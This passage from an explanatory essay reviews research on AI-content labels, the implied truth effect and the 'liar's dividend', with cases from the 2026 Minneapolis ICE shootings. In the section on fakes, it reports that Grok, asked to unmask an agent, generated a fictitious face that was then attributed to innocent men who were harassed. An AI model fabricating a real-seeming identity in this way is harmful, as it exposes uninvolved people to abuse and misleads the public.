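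Almost everyone told that AI had written the message believed the label, but it made no significant difference to their opinions. Opinions with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the message's effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

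In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults. A polling company had chosen them at random, so the results represent the population better than those from volunteer panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Readers who saw this label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy. The two groups did not differ in their support for the policy or their concern about online misinformation.

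The AI label lowered an article's perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when about half the sample had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the same label might reduce an article's credibility less today.

These results don't carry over directly to fake footage. An argument for paying student athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it, so a reader who learns that AI wrote it has little reason to change her mind. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected the factual errors in the arguments they used and chosen topics on which few people have strong views. But a clip of a woman selling her food stamps is evidence only if the woman exists. Viewers therefore have more reason to dismiss a clip labeled as AI-generated than readers have to dismiss a labeled essay, which is consistent with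 the large effects of Clark and Lewandowsky's warnings.

An AI label can probably make viewers doubt a video without changing their minds about its subject. In *From AI labels to trust*, an experiment with AI-generated videos, the label made people think the videos less authentic but had no direct effect on their trust or willingness to share them. The Republican committee's Talarico ad mixes real quotations with invented lines. A viewer who notices the label can reasonably go on disliking what Talarico wrote, but she can't tell from the label which lines are invented.

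### The implied truth effect

When a platform labels only some fakes, viewers may assume the unlabeled ones are real. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *The Implied Truth Effect*. MIT News reports that they showed 6,739 Americans true and false headlines formatted like Facebook posts. When some of the false stories carried warnings, people rated the false stories without warnings as more accurate. Adding "Verified" tags to the true stories removed this effect.

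Part of this inference is reasonable. Suppose a feed has 1,000 clips, of which 300 are AI-generated, and the platform labels 100 of those, which is about the labelling rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on four platforms. Of the 900 unlabelled clips, 200 are AI-generated, or 22 percent, compared with 30 percent of the whole feed. A viewer who understands the system should therefore trust an unlabelled clip slightly more than she would if there were no labels. A viewer who thinks the platform labels every AI-generated clip will take all 900 as real and be wrong about 200.

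Labelling only some AI clips can do more harm than good. Suppose a viewer would believe 150 of 300 AI clips if none were labelled. If 100 of them are labelled, and a label cuts her belief from 50 to 30 percent, she believes 30 of those. If the lack of a label raises her belief in the other 200 above 60 percent, she believes more than 150 in total.

| Belief in unlabelled AI clips | Labelled clips believed | Unlabelled clips believed | Total (150 without labels) |
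|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no implied truth effect) | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| 55% | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| 60% | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 65% | 30 | 130 | 160 |

If a platform labels one-third of the fakes and each label lowers belief by twenty points, a ten-point rise in belief in the others cancels the whole benefit, because there are two unlabelled fakes for every labelled one. If the platform labelled two-thirds, the rise would have to be forty points. If a label lowered belief by only about three points, roughly the gap in the German-led image study, a rise of one and a half points would cancel the benefit at one-third coverage.

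None of these studies measured that rise for AI video. The best evidence comes from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who found that labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. This matters because most of the misleading videos that X's volunteers flag are genuine footage with a false caption. The researchers also found that people believed more false claims when a third of the AI images were unlabeled than when all were labeled. That would happen even if a missing label reassured nobody, because people who saw the unlabeled images lost a useful warning.

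Spearing and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on AI labels for headlines that found no such spillover. They also cite studies in which warnings made people more doubtful of everything, the opposite of an implied truth effect. Both effects could occur in one feed, in different viewers.

The equivalent of a "Verified" tag already exists for some video. YouTube can show "Captured with a camera" when a file's Content Credentials confirm it. But most uploads lack that data, so a viewer who relied on the notice would have to doubt much real footage.

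### The case for labels, and against them

Labels lower belief in false material, and the specific warnings in the deepfake experiments removed half or more of a fake confession's effect. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that governments and platforms should also consider removing or banning deepfakes. Removal would keep more people from seeing deepfakes, but American courts have been hostile to bans, and a label leaves satire online. Many viewers also want labels, though that isn't evidence that labels work. In the image study, 75.7 percent of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms and 13.5 percent did not.

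Even a label that changes few viewers' minds can keep a reporter from treating a video as news if the reporter finds the original post, as Lead Stories did with the Atlanta clip. Surveys of viewers don't measure this effect.

Wrongly labeling a real recording as fake can lead people to discount genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the genuine Carter recording was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty based on the recording fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. A platform that uses a less careful detector to label more fakes will make this mistake more often. In 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had falsely flagged their images.

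The evidence supports prominent, specific labels on realistic clips presented as proof of an event. It is much weaker for the small or general notices that campaigns and platforms tend to use.

### Disclaimers, platform labels and editor's notes

In the deepfake experiments, the warning came before the video, and in the larger follow-up it stayed on screen alone for at least five seconds. An ad's disclaimer usually shares the screen with a talking face. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they missed a banner just below a still image, and even Hany Farid at first missed the notice in the Talarico ad. A sponsor who wanted viewers to understand the ad could open with a full-screen statement that Talarico never recorded the ad's words. The "AI" symbol proposed in Congress would still be a process label, which indicates only how the ad was made.

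A platform's AI label also describes how a clip was made. It should lower belief in the clip somewhat, but the image experiments give little reason to expect that fewer people will share it. Community notes on X can explain what is false about a clip, which makes them closer to harm labels, but they appear later.

None of these researchers tested an editor's note that appears days after publication. The nearest case is the ChatGPT notice at the end of the British article, which lowered perceived accuracy by about 4 percent of the scale among people the researchers had asked to read carefully. A later note probably does less, since even immediate corrections didn't repair the politicians' reputations in the Pelosi and Buma experiments.

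Fox's note also dealt only with process and did not address the claim about ransacking. If people keep believing a discredited story until they have another to replace it, the note needed to explain what was actually happening in the shops.

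## Real footage dismissed as AI

In an experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, fewer participants judged a man guilty when his genuine confession was wrongly labeled a deepfake. Anyone caught on camera can try for the same result by calling the recording fake. In 2018 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney called the advantage of doing this the "liar's dividend", and argued that a public accustomed to fakes would more readily doubt real evidence. In January 2026, after federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis, some people believed fake images of the killings while others rejected a genuine video.

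### The videos of Renee Good

On 7 January Jonathan Ross, an ICE agent, shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in her SUV. Several bystanders filmed the shooting, as did Ross on his phone. The website Alpha News obtained his video, and the White House shared it two days later. Reuters journalists verified and compared the videos for *New video of Renee Good's fatal encounter with ICE agent in Minneapolis*. Ross was in front of the moving car when he drew his gun. He fired three shots, the first a second later through the windscreen as the car moved past him, and the other two through the driver's side.

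Trump wrote that Good "ran over the ICE Officer". *5 years between George Floyd and Renee Good videos, confusion has increased* (Bauder, 2026) compares what newsrooms found. The New York Times synchronised two clips and concluded that the car did not run over the officer, Ross, while the Associated Press and The Washington Post couldn't tell whether it touched him. Vice President Vance cited Ross's video as proof of self-defence, and Chuck Schumer asked how anyone could watch it and agree with him. Neither called the video fake, and neither had a reason to, since both were using it as evidence.

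Nobody named in this coverage claimed that the videos of the shooting were AI-generated. The closest case is a clip, viewed millions of times, of an officer kicking over a candle at Good's memorial. Some users called it AI, but MEAWW's *Is the video showing DHS officer defacing Renee Nicole Good's memorial real?* found that it was authentic and that its background matched Google Street View.

### Fakes for both sides

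Ross wore a mask, so X users asked Grok to remove it, and Grok generated a fictitious face. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the picture soon circulated with the name Steve Grove, though it is unclear where the name came from. Tuquero (2026) reported in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that angry users attacked the Facebook page of Steven Grove, a Missouri gun shop owner who told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota. They also attacked Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

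Other fakes favoured the agent. On 8 January an X user posted an overhead image of the shooting and wrote that Good had "made contact with" the agent before he fired. *Overhead Still Image Of ICE Agent Opening Fire On Renee Good* (Malashenko, 2026) traced the image to a parody account, which later said it was AI-generated. Another fake image showed Good's car with an Antifa sticker and one advertising "transgender surgeries performed in this car". According to *There Were NOT Antifa and "Transgender Surgeries Performed In This Car" Stickers* (Miller, 2026), it began as a joke on a comedy account. Indicator's *'Digital desecrations'* (2026) covered synthetic videos that mocked her death.

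An AI-generated clip aimed at Good's sympathisers showed Beyoncé promising to pay the expenses of Good's children. Its TikTok maker had labelled it as AI (Schenk, 2026, *AI Video Of Beyoncé Announcing She Would Be Covering Expenses*), but people still took it for real.

Much of the false material was made without AI. In *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, Goldin (2026) found that users passed off photographs of a former wrestler as Good and of a stranger with a Nazi tattoo as the agent. Others shared an interview from the previous June in which Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, defended drivers who flee a mob, and claimed he was defending Good.

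### An altered picture on the Senate floor

On 24 January federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Someone used an AI tool to sharpen a very blurry frame from a bystander's video. Such tools can't recover detail the camera never recorded, so they fill the gaps with whatever looks plausible. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, found that the sharpened image included an agent with no head or hands.

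People on both sides used this picture. Some users saw a weapon in Pretti's right hand, where the verified footage shows a phone. On 29 January Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. The next day, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), his spokesperson said staff had not realised that the image "had been slightly edited" and regretted the error. "Slightly" understates the change, because the edit had removed a man's head.

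The liberal-leaning news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, made a similar error with a portrait of Pretti in which an AI edit had made his shoulders look broader. Snopes' *MS NOW shared AI-manipulated Alex Pretti photo on TV, website and YouTube* lists where the channel used it. MS NOW said it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing about the edit, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). The machine-written summary in the OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti* (2026) mentions a "quiet correction" but doesn't give its wording. The edit didn't change any fact about the killing, but it let critics such as the podcaster Joe Rogan accuse the channel of making Pretti more handsome.

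The New York Times' *False Posts and Altered Images Distort Views of Minnesota Shooting* (2026) reported that pro-Trump influencers were among those muddling the evidence with misdirection and fabricated content. A clip posted on Facebook on 28 January, with a caption calling it "AI enhanced", seemed to show Alex Pretti's gun going off in the hand of the agent who had taken it from him, which would help explain why other agents fired. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) argues that the clip should be called "AI-generated" because the muzzle flash, smoke and sparks aren't in the original.

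### "Oh honey... this is completely fabricated"

The clearest case of real footage being rejected came on the same day. The News Movement, a media company, published a video that its reporters filmed on 13 January, 11 days before Pretti's death. In it, Pretti appears to spit towards a federal vehicle and then kicks out its tail light, after which agents wrestle him to the ground. He gets away. What looks like a handgun is in his waistband, but he never touches it.

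The evidence that the video is real is strong. The BBC's facial recognition check gave a 97 percent match to Pretti, and his family told several outlets that he was the man in it. A witness named Max Shapiro also filmed the same scuffle separately (Biesecker and Bedayn, 2026, *11 days before he was shot and killed by ICE*).

Conservatives, including Trump, shared the video as proof that Pretti had been violent. *"That's AI" (It Isn't)*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, collects replies from people who were sure it was fake. One wrote, "Oh honey... this is completely fabricated." Another would treat it as AI unless the person who filmed it and at least one other witness gave sworn testimony. Some thought it must be fake because a MAGA account had posted it.

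The article argues that "it's AI" has become a respectable way to reject unwelcome evidence because it sounds cautious. The comments fit that claim, but the article doesn't count them, so they can't show how common the reaction was. Some commenters may have seen the headless agent that week and drawn the wrong lesson from it. Their certainty is harder to excuse, because the BBC's check and the family's confirmation were public.

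Thompson, Hsu and Myers write in *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America's political crisis* that people "widely dismissed" some real content from Minneapolis as AI. Their example is users who saw a gun where the footage showed a phone. Those users believed an altered image, which is a different mistake from dismissing a real one as AI.

### Trump and the White House window

The commenters had nothing of their own to hide, so they weren't benefiting from the liar's dividend in the original sense. President Trump came closer in September 2025, after an Instagram video showed someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of an upper window of the White House. An official told TIME that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance (*Trump Says Viral Video Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hours later, Trump told reporters that it had "got to be fake" because the windows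 were heavy and sealed shut.

Trump's own staff had already confirmed that the footage was real. Two people familiar with the matter had also said so, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KRDO. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who examined the Talarico ad, found no sign of AI in the footage. Newser's *Trump, WH Stories Differ on Items Tossed Out Window* gives his reasons, which include the shadow of the falling bag and the natural movement of the flags.

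Trump had little to gain, since nobody had accused him of anything, but he went on to describe the tactic himself in remarks quoted by Newsday: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He had more at stake that autumn, when the Canadian province of Ontario ran an advert with archive footage of Ronald Reagan defending free trade, which contradicted Trump's tariff policy. Trump said the footage was probably AI, but it came from the US National Archives.

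### Does crying "deepfake" work?

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran the main experiments on this question, five studies with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. They used four real scandals in which politicians, two from each party and none still active, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Participants read about a scandal, though in two studies some watched the video instead. They then saw either no reply or one that the researchers had written for the politician. One reply called the story misinformation and played on general uncertainty about what is true, and another called it misinformation and blamed political opponents.

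The table shows by how many standard deviations each reply raised support for the politician, compared with silence, in the two studies that included video. A rise of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

| Study | Reply | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | General uncertainty | +0.19 | No significant effect |
| February 2021 | Blames opponents | +0.15 | No significant effect |
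| November 2022 | General uncertainty | +0.24 | No significant effect |
| November 2022 | Blames opponents | +0.21 | +0.14 |

Claiming that a scandal was misinformation clearly helped the politician when the scandal was reported in text. In the first study, about 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. When the scandal was shown on video, the claim failed in three of four tests. The exception came just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling was high. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22 to 8 percent, so either change could explain the different result.

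The gains for text may have little to do with AI. In a third study, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, but its lead over a plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians used plain denials long before deepfakes existed. In another study, a fact-check that rejected the claim eliminated the gain.

These studies ended before most people had seen realistic AI video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested the claim again in early 2024 on 182 German speakers, most of them students. Each watched genuine footage of an American state politician, either a Republican or a Democrat, slurring a speech, and heard that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the Republican scored 4.39 after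 the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. The Democrat scored 4.07 after the deepfake claim and 3.01 after the apology.

The gap is large, but the study compared the lie with an apology, whereas the earlier video tests compared it with silence. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, which could lower the score by itself. The study's analysis suggests this. Participants who read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but this accounted for only about 0.20 of the 1.22-point overall difference. The participants also had no stake in either politician. The evidence that deepfake claims fail against video is therefore weaker than it looked in 2021, though nobody has overturned the finding. A new test would need a group that sees no reply, and viewers who have had Sora and Veo clips in their feeds for a year or two.

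Evidence from Sudan suggests that people don't automatically believe claims that a recording is AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* also examined replies to the public figure Ardol, who said that a damaging recording was AI-generated and blamed the opposition. Most commenters who discussed the point rejected his explanation because the recording contained inside jokes and local jargon that they thought AI couldn't produce. That argument will persuade fewer people as AI tools improve.

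### Is doubt the main harm?

Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Axios that the main harm "is not that people will be duped" by AI material. He worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University added that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may start to assume that everything is fake until proven otherwise.

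So far, believing fakes has caused more documented harm than dismissing real footage as AI. A Missouri shopkeeper received a flood of abuse because strangers believed that a face Grok had made up was real. Durbin's staff, MS NOW, ZDF and Fox News all mistook synthetic or altered material for real. In the Utah experiment, most viewers believed the AI-generated speaker was real, and Dan found that fake scandal videos damaged politicians' reputations. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake left viewers with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician even though they rated its credibility low.

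There is less evidence that genuine video has lost its power to persuade. It consists of comments that no one has counted, two dismissals by Trump that journalists quickly disproved, and experiments in which calling a real video fake often didn't work. In Minneapolis, analysts used footage to show that Pretti was holding a phone, which contradicted officials' claims that he had threatened the agents. Officials defended both shootings by disputing what the videos meant, without claiming they were AI-generated.

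Persily's view is partly a prediction, however, and the stakes differ. Believing that Beyoncé paid a family's bills does little damage, but if enough people, or a jury, refused to believe a genuine recording of a killing, those responsible could escape punishment. The two harms reinforce each other, because each exposed fake gives people another reason to doubt real footage. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute told DW that people might also release fakes on purpose to drown out accurate footage of deadly encounters with ICE. This tactic could work even if it persuaded no one that a particular video is false.

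Doubt is also harder to detect than belief. People taken in by a fake may share it or abuse the wrong Steve Grove, and a reporter can find those posts, but people who scroll past a real video because they assume it is probably AI leave no post to find.
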